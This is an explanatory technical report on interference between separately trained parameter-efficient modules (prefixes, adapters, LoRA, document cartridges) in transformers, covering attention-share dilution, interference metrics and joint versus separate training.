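# Why separately trained prefixes, adapters and LoRA modules interfere when combined, and what joint training changes

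## What the modules are and how they are combined

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, its weights. Developers set these weights by training the network to predict text, and nearly all such networks use a design called the transformer. Developers can specialise a pretrained transformer by continuing to train all of its weights (fine-tuning), but then every task needs its own full copy of the model. To avoid these copies, they can freeze the pretrained weights and train a small add-on, a *module*, for each task. The main kinds are prefixes, adapters and LoRA updates.

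These modules usually work well one at a time, but problems arise when two are trained separately and then used together. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, combined two prefixes trained on Yelp reviews, one for negative sentiment and one for Mexican food, to generate negative reviews of Mexican restaurants. With only the negative prefix, an automatic classifier labelled 98.93% of the generated texts negative. With only the Mexican-food prefix, 73.60% were on topic. With both, 41.07% were negative and 59.87% were on topic. Sentiment in that dataset has only two values, so the result for sentiment was below the 50% expected by chance.

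### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers. In BART-large, the model used for the Yelp figures, *d* is 1,024; in GPT-3 it is 12,288. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and a token's vector at any stage is called its hidden state. Every layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each token separately.

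In the attention sublayer, three weight matrices turn each hidden state $x$ into a query $q = W_q x$, a key $k = W_k x$ and a value $v = W_v x$. The layer compares the query of the current token with the keys of all the tokens available to it, which in a model that writes text from left to right are the token itself and the earlier ones. The softmax function converts the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

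$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad h = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. The weights add up to one, so giving one position more weight leaves less for the others. A layer runs this calculation several times in parallel with smaller matrices. Each copy is an attention head (BART-large has 16 per attention sublayer), and another matrix, $W_o$, mixes the heads' outputs.

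The feed-forward sublayer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that widens it, typically to 4*d* numbers. It then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that narrows it again. Each sublayer adds its output to the hidden state through a residual connection, and a normalisation step keeps the numbers in range. The hidden state is therefore a running sum, called the residual stream, and a change made in a low layer reaches every layer above it.

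### Where each module acts

The simplest add-on changes only the input. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed *p* trained vectors $P$ in front of the embedded text $X$. The frozen model processes $[P; X]$ as if the text began with a few extra words, though the vectors need not match any real word. Five such vectors have 20,480 parameters in total for a version of the T5 model with 11 billion weights. A trained prompt is less powerful than the modules below, and this literature mostly uses it for comparison.

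A **prefix** acts in every attention layer. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, introduced it for tasks such as turning tables into text, where it took about 250,000 parameters, some 0.1% of the model. In each attention layer, *l* trained keys $P_K$ and *l* trained values $P_V$ go before the keys and values of the text, and the head attends over $[P_K; K]$ and $[P_V; V]$. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, showed that the output of a head with a prefix can be rewritten as

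$$h' = (1-\lambda)\,h + \lambda\,\Delta h$$

where $h$ is what the head would have produced without the prefix, and $\Delta h$, the prefix's offset, is the average of the prefix's own values under the softmax weights. The number $\lambda$ is the prefix's attention share, the fraction of the head's total weight that falls on it. If the exponentiated scores add up to 3 for the text and 1 for the prefix, $\lambda$ is 0.25, and the head keeps three quarters of its old output. The share depends on the query, so it varies from token to token.

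An exponential is never zero, so $\lambda$ is never zero either, and as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out, no prefix is neutral on an ordinary head. An engineer also cannot fold a prefix into the head's own weights. Given a single token, a head without a prefix outputs that token's value, which is a linear function of the input. With a prefix, it outputs a blend whose proportions change with the input, and no choice of weight matrices reproduces that.

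Prefixes have recently also been used in place of long documents. *Cartridges++* (2026) defines a document prefix of this kind, called a *cartridge*, as trained keys and values in each layer of a frozen model, the same structure as an ordinary prefix. Cartridges are trained to bring the model's next-token probabilities closer to those it gives when the document itself is in its context. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) compressed patient records averaging 11,700 tokens into about 585 trained positions each.

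An **adapter** is a small network of its own. In the design of Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, it takes the output $h$ of a sublayer, squeezes it down to *r* numbers, applies a nonlinear function $f$, expands it back to *d* numbers and adds the result:

$$h' = h + W_{up}\, f(W_{down}\, h)$$

They put one adapter after each of the two sublayers in every layer. Each adapter has $2rd + d + r$ parameters, including biases. On the GLUE collection of language tasks, their adapters added 3.6% more parameters to the model per task and scored 80.0 on average, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning. A parallel version tested by He and colleagues computes its addition from the sublayer's input $x$ instead of its output. It beat the sequential version in every comparison they made.

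**LoRA**, short for low-rank adaptation, changes a weight matrix directly. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replaced the output $W_0 x$ of a frozen matrix with

$$W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A x$$

where $B$ has only *r* columns, $A$ has only *r* rows, and $\alpha$ is a constant. (Most formulas omit the factor $\alpha/r$ and treat it as part of $BA$.) A square matrix in GPT-3 holds about 151 million numbers; a rank-4 update to it holds 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so at the beginning of training the update does nothing, and *BaLoRA* (2026) still describes the standard recipe in these terms. After training one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ once and for all, so the model runs no slower than before, and subtract it again to restore the original.

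The BART-large counts below come from Huang and colleagues, and the GPT-3 counts come from Hu and colleagues. Where two figures appear, Hu and colleagues tested two sizes.

| Add-on | Where it acts | Parameters, BART-large | Parameters, GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Input only | 0.10 million | 3.2 million |
| Prefix | Keys and values in every attention layer | 2.43 million | 20.2 million |
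| Adapter | After or beside a sublayer | 2.33 million | 7.1 or 40.1 million |
| LoRA | Selected weight matrices | 2.51 million | 4.7 or 37.7 million |

Hu and colleagues' prefix trains one vector per position and layer instead of the usual key and value, so its parameter count is not quite comparable. The BART-large column is more useful for what follows because Huang and colleagues used 33 prefix positions, an adapter width of 19 and a LoRA rank of 17, which makes the three modules nearly the same size. Differences in how badly they interfere are therefore unlikely to come from size alone. The trained prompt is about 24 times smaller, so its size may affect its results.

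### Putting two modules into one model

Prefixes combine by concatenation, which changes no parameters. In the running example, the keys in every attention layer become $[P_{neg}; P_{mex}; K]$ and the values follow the same order, so each head divides its attention among the negative prefix, the Mexican-food prefix and the text. Clive, Cao and Rei (2021) used the same layout in *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation*, with one general prefix for the task and another chosen by a label on the input, but they trained the two together.

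Adapters can be combined in more ways. In sequence, the first adapter's output goes into the second, so the order matters. In parallel, both adapters receive the same input and the layer adds both outputs to the residual stream. *Adapters* (Poth, Sterz and colleagues, 2023) describes a software library that uses "Parallel" differently, for a block that copies the input and runs each adapter on its own copy, with its own output head. That would give two reviews, one negative and one about Mexican food. The library's "Average" block mixes the outputs with weights that the user chooses, while "Fuse" mixes them through an extra layer that needs training.

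For LoRA the usual combination is a sum:

$$W = W_0 + \lambda_1 B_1 A_1 + \lambda_2 B_2 A_2$$

These $\lambda$s are fixed coefficients, unrelated to attention share. Setting both to 1 gives the plain sum, and setting both to one half gives the average. Placing the columns of $B_1$ and $B_2$ side by side and stacking the rows of $A_1$ and $A_2$ produces two larger matrices whose product is exactly the plain sum, which is why some papers speak of "concatenating" LoRA modules. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) compared the plain sum with a version that halves every update, using four public LoRA modules for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. Each merge changed the weights at up to 224 places in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

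Averaging the thin matrices separately gives a different result from averaging their products $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$. The product of $(B_1+B_2)/2$ and $(A_1+A_2)/2$ contains the terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, which neither training run produced. Averaging the parameters of adapters also does not in general average their outputs, because each adapter has a nonlinear function in the middle.

Some papers use "combining" to mean training different kinds of modules together on a single task. The best design from He and colleagues put a short prefix in the attention sublayers and a parallel adapter beside the feed-forward sublayers. It matched their own full fine-tuning run while training 6.7% as many parameters. Because both parts learned the same task together, this result is not evidence that modules from different training runs will work together.

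### Separate, joint and shared training

Let $\phi_1$ be the parameters of the negative module and $\phi_2$ those of the Mexican-food module. **Separate training** uses two runs, each with only one module in the model. One run chooses $\phi_1$ to minimise the error $L_1(\phi_1)$ on negative reviews, and the other chooses $\phi_2$ to minimise the error $L_2(\phi_2)$ on reviews of Mexican restaurants. **Joint training** minimises $L_{12}(\phi_1, \phi_2)$, the error with both modules active, so each module can adjust to the other. A **shared multi-task module** is one set of parameters $\phi$ that minimises $L_1(\phi) + L_2(\phi)$ on the pooled data. This avoids interference between modules but leaves no separate parts to remove or recombine later.

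Papers use "joint" for both of the last two arrangements, and for others too. Lester and colleagues describe a baseline as tuned on all tasks "jointly", meaning that they trained all the weights of a single model on the pooled tasks. Huang and colleagues count as joint training of prefixes a method by Gu and colleagues that links several prefixes through a common latent space. A claim that joint training helps, or fails to, means little unless the reader knows which of these the experimenters ran.

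Hardalov and colleagues compared all three regimes: one prefix per document trained in isolation, such prefixes trained with randomly chosen others present in some of the examples, and a single large prefix for the whole collection. Their case also shows that joint training does not always require special data. A question about one patient's record has the same answer whichever other records are loaded, so ordinary single-document questions are enough. Training data for negative reviews of Mexican restaurants is harder to find because each text must have both properties.

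### Why people train modules apart

Combining modules is appealing partly because a few modules can cover many combinations of properties. The Yelp data have two sentiments and three cuisines, so five modules cover six combinations. Adding past and present tense brings the total to seven modules and twelve combinations, and the gap widens with every further property. Under separate training, adding a module takes one more run and leaves the old modules unchanged, so Huang and colleagues count *N* + *M* single runs for *N* existing modules and *M* new ones. Under joint training, adding a module means repeating at least part of the training.

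In their experiments, going from two controlled properties to three took 6.42 hours with separately trained prefixes and 30.13 hours with Gu and colleagues' method, which needed retraining. Joint training doesn't account for all of the difference, so the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of separate training. Gu and colleagues' method also trains an autoencoder and has 866 million trainable parameters, against 2.43 million for an ordinary prefix. A single shared prefix has a similar problem. Hardalov and colleagues note that adding or updating one document means encoding the whole collection again.

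Data are often the harder constraint. Huang and colleagues note that texts labelled for several properties at once are hard to obtain. Sometimes a label is already available, as when Clive and colleagues took the topic of a BBC article from its web address, but this can't be relied on. In other cases the data exist but no one is allowed to pool them. Li and Liang suggested training a separate prefix for each user, only on that user's data, to keep the data apart.

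Users now load several modules at once, which the early papers did not claim would work. Houlsby and colleagues wrote that a model with adapters has "perfect memory of previous tasks", which is true as long as only one adapter runs at a time. Hu and colleagues likewise described switching tasks by subtracting one LoRA update and adding another. Many people who combine modules cannot train them jointly. Someone who downloads two finished LoRA modules from a public hub, the situation that Aharon and colleagues study, typically has neither training set and can only add up the weights.

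## How interference is measured

Two finished modules are enough to test how much performance each loses when the other is present. Measuring how much of that loss comes from training them separately also requires a jointly trained version, which is often unavailable. Researchers therefore use several measures, which can give very different results for the same pair.

### Four measures

| Measure | What it compares | Needs a joint training run? |
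|---|---|---|
| Retention drop | A module's score on its task when alone, and its score with the other modules present | No |
| Gap to joint training | The scores of jointly and separately trained modules, all of them inserted together | Yes |
| Mutual interference | The hidden states of those same two models | Yes |
| Excess loss | The loss on each task of the combined model, and that of the module trained for the task | No |

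Excess loss measures the retention drop as a rise in loss instead of a fall in accuracy. The loss is the error that training minimises, which for a language model is usually the average negative log-probability of the correct token. Theorists prefer loss to accuracy because it changes smoothly with the weights, whereas accuracy jumps when an answer flips from right to wrong.

An invented example shows how the two score-based measures fit together. Suppose the frozen model scores 40 on some task with no module and 80 with the task's module alone. With a second, separately trained module added, the score is 50. Two modules trained jointly score 76. The retention drop is 30 points, and it splits into two parts:

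$$80 - 50 = (80 - 76) + (76 - 50) = 4 + 26$$

Joint training also loses the 4 points, perhaps because the two tasks compete for the same small capacity. It avoids losing the other 26, which are the gap to joint training. If the joint modules had scored only 52, the retention drop would still be 30, but 28 of those points would have nothing to do with separate training. The retention drop alone therefore can't show how much of the loss comes from training the modules separately.

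Comparing separate training with joint training measures interference reliably only if the joint run is good. Texts with both labels are scarce, so the joint modules may have seen less data, and a badly tuned joint run makes separate training look harmless. *LoRA-Diffusion* (2026), a paper on modules for language models that generate text by removing noise in steps, found that adapters lost substantial accuracy when trained on the pooled data of three tasks instead of one task at a time. Anyone who used that pooled run as the reference would find a small gap because the run itself was poor, even if the separately trained modules interfered.

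Merging can also improve on a module's standalone score. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (Moayedikia, 2026) describes an experiment that merged pairs of BERT models fine-tuned on four language tasks. In 73 of 240 evaluations, the merged model had a lower validation loss than the model trained for the task, so the excess loss was negative. Fine-tuned models often overfit their training data, and merging can undo some of that.

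Papers use the word "gap" for more than one of these quantities. In the result tables of Huang and colleagues, the "performance gap" is the difference between controlling one property and controlling two, which is a retention drop. The "loss gap" in *Task Vector Bases* (2025) also measures retention, as the excess loss over the fine-tuned model. *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (2026) describes the conventional test of merged models as measuring how well they preserve task-specific performance, which is also retention. In that paper's "joint-task evaluation", "joint" describes the test, and the modules still come from separate runs. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does include a comparison with joint training. Its reference is a single model trained on all the tasks, which this report calls a shared multi-task module.

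### The distance between hidden states

Task scores show that something went wrong without showing where in the model it happened. Huang and colleagues therefore defined mutual interference on the hidden states. Write $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ for modules trained separately, each on texts labelled for one property, and $\tilde\phi_1$ and $\tilde\phi_2$ for modules trained together on texts labelled for both. Let $H(x, \phi_1, \phi_2)$ be the output of a transformer layer that receives input $x$ with both modules in place. Then

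$$\mathrm{MI} = \left\lVert H(x, \hat\phi_1, \hat\phi_2) - H(x, \tilde\phi_1, \tilde\phi_2) \right\rVert$$

They computed this norm at each layer and averaged it over the Yelp data, which gives a curve across the layers.

Huang and colleagues approximate the interference that separate training adds by measuring the distance from a jointly trained model. They reasoned that modules trained together on doubly labelled texts have learned to cooperate, so the interference left between them should be about as small as it can be. A model with only one module would be the wrong reference, because a model writing a negative review of a Mexican restaurant should have different hidden states from one writing any negative review. One also cannot read the interference directly off a deep network, because each layer transforms whatever the layers below produced. In the invented example, the distance from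 the jointly trained model corresponds to the 26 points and leaves out the 4.

Comparing hidden states is also safer than comparing the modules' parameters, because different parameters can produce the same output. Reordering a prefix's key-value pairs changes the list of parameters but not the output of any attention head. Similarly, two LoRA modules can have quite different matrices $A$ and $B$ but the same product $BA$.

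Across the 12 layers plotted, the distance grows with depth for prefixes, which add new keys and values in every layer. It ends lower for trained prompts, which are inserted only once, at the input. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that interference accumulates with each insertion. They also derive a positive lower bound on interference for prefixes.

The shape of the prefix curve is not enough to establish that, because a change in a low layer reaches every layer above it through the residual stream. The distance at layer 8 includes disturbances from layers 1 to 7 and could grow even if nothing new entered at layer 8. The prompt curve is a partial control, since the disturbance from prompts also travels upward without further insertions. But the prompts had about one twenty-fourth as many parameters as the prefixes and changed the model's behaviour much less. A cleaner test would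 insert prefixes of the same total size into the first three layers, then the first six, and so on. Dividing each distance by the typical length of the hidden states at that layer would also help, because a raw norm depends on their scale.

Huang and colleagues report that the distance at the last layer is in line with the loss of control over the text, but their detailed scores support this only for sentiment. Averaged over all combinations, the retention drop for sentiment was about 37 points with prefixes and 6 with prompts. For the type of cuisine, the drops were almost equal, at 9.4 and 8.8 points. A single distance per layer cannot capture this variation between properties, because it adds up every difference between the hidden states, including those that don't affect the words the model produces.

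Another serious weakness of the definition is that it has no baseline for chance differences between training runs. Two joint runs that start from different random seeds can perform equally well and still produce different hidden states. The distance between those states is a noise floor, and only a distance well above it should count as interference. If separately and jointly trained modules lie 12 units apart and two joint runs lie 10 apart (again invented numbers), most of the apparent interference is ordinary variation between runs.

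Variation between fine-tuning seeds can be large enough to matter. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared image models fine-tuned to recognise birds. Average similarity was about 0.89 between two models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed, and about 0.80 between models pretrained by different methods. Part of the shortfall from 1 comes from the similarity measure, which gives a score below 1 even when a model is compared with itself. Changing the seed therefore lowered similarity by a good part of the amount that changing the pretraining method did.

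A noise floor takes only a few repeated runs to estimate. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) derives a measure of social bias from a model's hidden states and uses it to compare the effects of two fine-tuning datasets. The average shift was 0.270 for one dataset and −0.112 for the other. Three runs per dataset gave standard deviations of 0.013 and 0.024, so the difference of 0.38 was far larger than the variation between runs. For mutual interference, the equivalent would be to repeat the joint training two or three times and report the distances between the results.

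### The model with no module, and chance

Interpreting a retention drop also requires the score of the model with no module. In the invented example, the module raised that score from 40 to 80, and the separately trained pair scored 50, keeping 10 of the 40 points gained. If the model with no module had scored 55, the same pair would have been 5 points worse than using no module.

Huang and colleagues also trained modules for German-to-English translation, some to make the translation include given keywords and others to put it in a given tense. With only a keyword LoRA module, 87.94% of the keywords appeared. Combining several modules lowered this to 50.79%, slightly below the 50.98% measured with no module, so the keyword module's benefit was lost. For tense, the model got 79.52% right with no module, 84.32% with the tense module alone and 74.16% with several modules combined. The tense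 module had added 4.80 points, and combining it with others removed 10.16.

When a property has only two values, chance is a second point of comparison, and an experimenter has to report results for both values. With combined prefixes, averaged over the three cuisines, 60.98% of the Yelp texts written under the positive prefix were positive, a seemingly modest decline from 70.67% when that prefix was used alone. Under the negative prefix, only 34.08% were negative, so 65.92% were positive, slightly more than under the positive prefix. The prefixes had stopped controlling sentiment, and the 60.98% came from a general lean towards positive text.

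Averages over tasks can also hide damage. In *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) made thousands of small random changes to a language model's weights, selected those that helped with a particular task, and merged them in pairs. These "experts" are selected rather than trained, but measuring them poses the same problem. Simply averaging the best expert for each of two tasks raised the mean score by 0.36 percentage points over the unmodified model, across 525 evaluations on five models. But the worse-off task lost 0.33 points on average, and both tasks improved in only 26.9% of cases. *Task Vector Bases* reports a similar case for merged image classifiers, where the excess loss was small for most tasks but 5.02 on SUN397, a dataset of scene photographs.

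One more run shows what kind of damage a second module does. For updates $u$ and $v$ to the weights $\theta_0$, Ji and colleagues define the interaction on a task with loss $L$ as

$$I = L(\theta_0 + u + v) - L(\theta_0 + u) - L(\theta_0 + v) + L(\theta_0)$$

If $u$ is the module for the task, rearranging gives its excess loss:

$$L(\theta_0 + u + v) - L(\theta_0 + u) = \left[L(\theta_0 + v) - L(\theta_0)\right] + I$$

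The bracketed term is the harm that $v$ does to the task without $u$, and the rest is interaction. Scores can be split the same way. If the second module in the invented example lowers the score from 40 to 35 when used alone, then 5 of the 30 lost points are direct harm and 25 come from interaction. Two modules can therefore worsen each other's results without interacting, if each is bad for the other's task.

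A full measurement of interference between two modules compares five models on both tasks: the frozen model with nothing added, the model with each module alone, the model with the separately trained pair, and the model with the jointly trained pair. Few experiments include all five.

### Composability and its blind spot

Moayedikia turns excess loss into a definition. Let $\theta_k$ be the weights fine-tuned for task $k$, let $\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_0$ be its task vector, and let $\theta(\lambda) = \theta_0 + \sum_k \lambda_k \tau_k$ be the merged model. For a tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the collection of task vectors is *ε-composable* at the weights $\lambda$ if

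$$L_k(\theta(\lambda)) \le L_k(\theta_k) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every task } k$$

The bound must hold for every task, because a bound on the average could be met by a merged model that did much worse on one task but well on the others. The definition concerns only the loss, so a merged model can satisfy it with different answers from the specialists, as long as they are about as good. Moayedikia also relates the excess loss to the curvature of each task's loss. Prefixes have no task vector, but the same inequality makes sense for them if $\theta(\lambda)$ stands for the frozen model with all the prefixes inserted.

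Moayedikia points out that the definition counts modules that learned nothing as perfectly composable. If every $\tau_k$ is zero, the merged model and the specialists are all the same pretrained model, so the collection is composable for any $\varepsilon$. The retention drop has the same flaw, which matters when interpreting the small drop for trained prompts in the Yelp experiment. Used alone, the prompts produced the requested sentiment 52.00% of the time for positive and 56.27% for negative, barely above chance, so there was little performance to lose. Aharon and colleagues also found a publicly available LoRA module whose weight update was so small that it did practically nothing.

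A small experiment by Moayedikia shows the flaw. It used a classifier with 15 parameters, simple enough to compute every loss exactly, and trained it on two tasks with a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. As the penalty grew, the excess loss on one task fell steadily from 0.187 to 0.011, so the strongest penalty was best by that measure alone. But the merged model's loss on the two tasks together improved only slightly at first, from 0.928 with no penalty to 0.923, and then rose towards the starting model's 1.234 as the penalty stopped the modules from learning.

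The same experiment included a jointly trained model, which had a loss of 0.911, so even the plain merge achieved about 95% of joint training's improvement over the starting model. This percentage is much more useful than the excess loss, although results from a 15-parameter classifier can't be used to predict how large transformers behave.

### Repeated runs and equal strength

Scores vary between training runs, as hidden states do. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated LoRA training with everything fixed except the seed, which sets the starting values of $A$ and the order of the data. The variance between runs was about twice the variance from testing on a limited number of examples. An error bar based only on the size of the test set therefore leaves out the larger source of error.

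In the Yelp experiment, each score for a combination is based on 375 generated texts, which gives a sampling error of about 2.6 points for scores near 50%. If training variance were twice the sampling variance here too, the standard error would be about 4.5 points for a single score and about 6.3 for the difference between two scores. A drop would then have to exceed roughly 13 points to be distinguishable from noise. The fall from 98.93% to 41.07% for negative reviews of Mexican restaurants is well above that threshold, but the prompts' fall from 46.67% to 40.80% on Asian food, when combined with positive sentiment, is below it.

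Repeating runs doesn't help if the modules being compared differ in strength. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) merged LoRA modules trained for different lengths of time on image classification. For most merging methods, the merged model's accuracy peaked after only 128 training steps, then fell. Merging coefficients also matter. In Moayedikia's BERT experiment, the mean excess loss was −0.01 with a merging weight of 0.5 and 0.70 with a weight of 1. So a method that appears to reduce interference may only be using modules that were trained less or scaled down. Comparing methods at equal performance on each module's own task, with the same merging coefficients, rules out that explanation.

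## How two prefixes compete inside one attention layer

All the keys in an attention head share one softmax denominator, so adding a second prefix takes weight away from both the first prefix and the text. This is one cause of interference between prefixes, and it can be derived exactly with simple algebra, whereas scores and distances only measure how much two modules interfere.

### One prefix

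For a single head and a single query $q$, each key $k$ adds $\exp(q \cdot k/\sqrt{d_k})$ to the softmax denominator. The sum of these terms over a group of keys is the group's *attention mass*, a term from *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (Zweiger, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing the stored keys and values of long texts. Let $M_0$ be the mass of the text's keys and $M_1$ the mass of the prefix's keys. Let $h_0$ be the head's output without the prefix, and let $D_1$ be the prefix's offset, which is the average of the prefix's values weighted by a softmax over the prefix's keys alone.

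The head adds up all the values, each multiplied by its exponentiated score, and divides by the total mass. The text's part of that sum is $M_0 h_0$, because $h_0$ is the same sum divided by $M_0$. The prefix's part is $M_1 D_1$ for the same reason. The output with the prefix is therefore

$$h_1 = \frac{M_0 h_0 + M_1 D_1}{M_0 + M_1} = s_1 h_0 + t_1 D_1, \qquad t_1 = \frac{M_1}{M_0 + M_1}, \quad s_1 = 1 - t_1$$

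This is He and colleagues' formula, with $t_1$ in place of their $\lambda$ for the attention share. Huang and colleagues use $\lambda$ for the text's share, $s_1$, so their version looks reversed.

For a given query, the offset $D_1$ does not depend on the text, but the share $t_1$ does, because its denominator includes $M_0$. If the query were all zeros, each key would contribute exactly 1 to its group's mass, so the mass would equal the number of keys in the group. A 33-position prefix, the size used in the Yelp experiment, would then get 25% of the attention with a 100-token text and 3% with a 1,000-token text. Training can raise the scores of the prefix's keys, but the text's mass still tends to grow with its length.

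Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, blame this trade-off for the poor results of prefixes on recent large models. A prefix that is long relative to the input drowns out the input, and one that is short relative to the input has little effect. (One formula in their paper leaves the text's mass out of the denominator, which would make the prefix's share always 1. The formula they start from is correct.)

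The effect of a prefix is easiest to see as a shift away from $h_0$:

$$h_1 - h_0 = t_1 (D_1 - h_0)$$

A prefix leaves the output for a given query unchanged if $D_1 = h_0$, but this can hold only for particular texts because $h_0$ varies with the text. An offset of zero can still change the output. For example, if $h_0 = (10, 0)$, $D_1 = (0, 0)$ and the prefix's share of attention is one half, the output falls to $(5, 0)$.

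### Two prefixes

A second prefix with mass $M_2$ and offset $D_2$ adds one more term to the numerator and one to the denominator:

$$h_{12} = g\,h_0 + a\,D_1 + b\,D_2$$

$$g = \frac{M_0}{M_0+M_1+M_2}, \qquad a = \frac{M_1}{M_0+M_1+M_2}, \qquad b = \frac{M_2}{M_0+M_1+M_2}$$

The numerators are the same as before, but the denominator is larger. So $a$ is smaller than $t_1$, $b$ is smaller than $t_2$, and $g$ is smaller than both $s_1$ and $s_2$. The size of the reduction follows directly:

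$$a = (1-b)\,t_1, \qquad b = (1-a)\,t_2$$

Each prefix's share of the attention falls by a fraction equal to the share the other prefix now holds. The text loses weight in the same way, since $g = (1-b)\,s_1$.

All of this is exact. *Hydragen* (2024), a method for serving many requests that begin with the same text, relies on the same identity, and its appendix contains a short proof. *Context Memorization for Efficient Long Context Generation* (2026) applies the merging rule repeatedly to any number of blocks of keys and values. The order of the blocks does not affect the sum.

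For a given query in one head, adding the second prefix changes the shares but not $D_1$. This loss of share, called dilution here, does not require the tasks to conflict. Two prefixes for compatible properties dilute each other as much as two for incompatible ones if their masses are the same.

Suppose the text has mass 1, the first prefix mass 1 and the second prefix mass 3. Let $h_0 = (0,0)$, $D_1 = (4,0)$ and $D_2 = (0,4)$, where the first coordinate can be read as negative sentiment and the second as Mexican food.

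| In the head | Text's share | First prefix's share | Second prefix's share | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and first prefix | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | (2, 0) |
| Text and second prefix | 1/4 | – | 3/4 | (0, 3) |
| Text and both prefixes | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | (0.8, 2.4) |

The first prefix loses 60% of its effect and the second only 20%, so dilution hurts the weaker one more. The shifts from $h_0$ give a general rule:

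$$h_{12} - h_0 = (1-b)(h_1 - h_0) + (1-a)(h_2 - h_0)$$

Here that is $0.4 \times (2,0) + 0.8 \times (0,3)$, which gives $(0.8, 2.4)$ again.

With a longer text, each prefix gets a smaller share of the attention, but each loses a smaller fraction of that share when the other is added. With a text mass of 10 instead of 1, the first prefix's share is 9.1% alone and 7.1% beside the second, a loss of about a fifth instead of three fifths.

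By the same rule, the combined shift can also be too large. If each prefix alone produces the same shift $S$, together they produce $(2 - a - b)S$, which equals $(1+g)S$ and is always more than $S$. With the masses above, it is $1.2S$. This could matter for the Yelp prefixes, which all learned from restaurant reviews. Each may push the model towards the general style of a review as well as towards its own property. Combining them would then make the shared style too strong, while dilution would weaken the properties that differ.

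### What separate training leaves open

A prefix trained alone has to produce the right output alone, and for a single query many combinations of share and offset do that equally well. The first prefix could reach $(2,0)$ with a share of 1/2 and an offset of $(4,0)$. It could also do so with a share of 1/4 and an offset of $(8,0)$, or with a share of 4/5 and an offset of $(2.5,0)$. Next to the second prefix, the three versions no longer behave alike:

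| First prefix: mass and offset | Output alone | Output with the second prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, (8, 0) | (2, 0) | (0.62, 2.77) |
| 1, (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (0.8, 2.4) |
| 4, (2.5, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.25, 1.5) |

These versions of the first prefix would give the same result in a test on this query alone. Training on many queries and texts, for which $h_0$ differs, narrows the choice, but the training objective doesn't depend on how the prefix's mass compares with another prefix's.

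Zweiger and colleagues faced a similar problem when they replaced a long block of keys and values with a short one. They wanted the short block to keep working when other text came after it, so for each query they matched its own averaged output and its mass to those of the long block. If both match, the head's output is right whatever else is in the context. A prefix that stands in for a document can copy the mass of the document's tokens, but a prefix for negative sentiment has no original to copy, so it has no obviously correct mass.

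### Twenty prefixes

With $N$ prefixes of equal mass $m$ and a text of mass 1, each prefix has a share of

$$\frac{m}{1 + Nm}$$

With 20 prefixes, each one's share of the attention stays below 5%, however large $m$ is. If $m = 1$, the share falls from 50% for a prefix used alone to 1/21, or 4.8%. If $m = 3$, it falls from 75% to 4.9%. The drop is much smaller for prefixes that take little attention even when used alone. If $m = 0.01$, the share falls only from 0.99% to 0.83%.

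Document prefixes are large, so they are closer to the bad end of this range. Hardalov and colleagues trained 585-position patient cartridges. If every key had the same score, one of these cartridges would get 85% of the attention when combined with a 100-token question. With 20 cartridges, each would get 5.0%, and the question's share would fall from 15% to 0.8%, so the model would also have trouble attending to the question.

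A key's score depends on the query, though, so the relevant cartridge can still receive most of the attention. Suppose a question about one patient gives that patient's cartridge a mass of 20 and each of the other 19 a mass of 0.05. The relevant cartridge then receives 91% of the attention, compared with 95% when it is the only cartridge loaded. Dilution is severe only if irrelevant cartridges also score highly. Separate training does nothing to prevent this, because no training example penalises a cartridge's keys for scoring highly on questions about another patient's record.

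Hardalov and colleagues found that accuracy with all 20 cartridges loaded was 26.0% after isolated training and 77.8% after joint training. The jointly trained cartridges went through the same softmax with the same number of competitors, so the extra terms in the softmax denominator can't by themselves explain the low accuracy after isolated training.

Combining cartridges changes more than their attention shares. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, traced about half the loss with eight cartridges to duplicated start-of-text tokens. Position matters too. Many recent models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which makes the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Hardalov and colleagues number the question's tokens after all the loaded cartridges, so most cartridges are further from the question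 than they were when trained alone. The mixture formula still holds, but its masses and offsets differ from those in the single-cartridge case.

### How joint training could compensate

Suppose the ideal output for a negative review of a Mexican restaurant is $(2,3)$, the full effect of both prefixes. Changing the prefixes' masses can't produce this output. The shares are positive and add up to one, so the output always lies inside the triangle with corners $h_0$, $D_1$ and $D_2$, which here are $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$. The point $(2,3)$ is outside that triangle.

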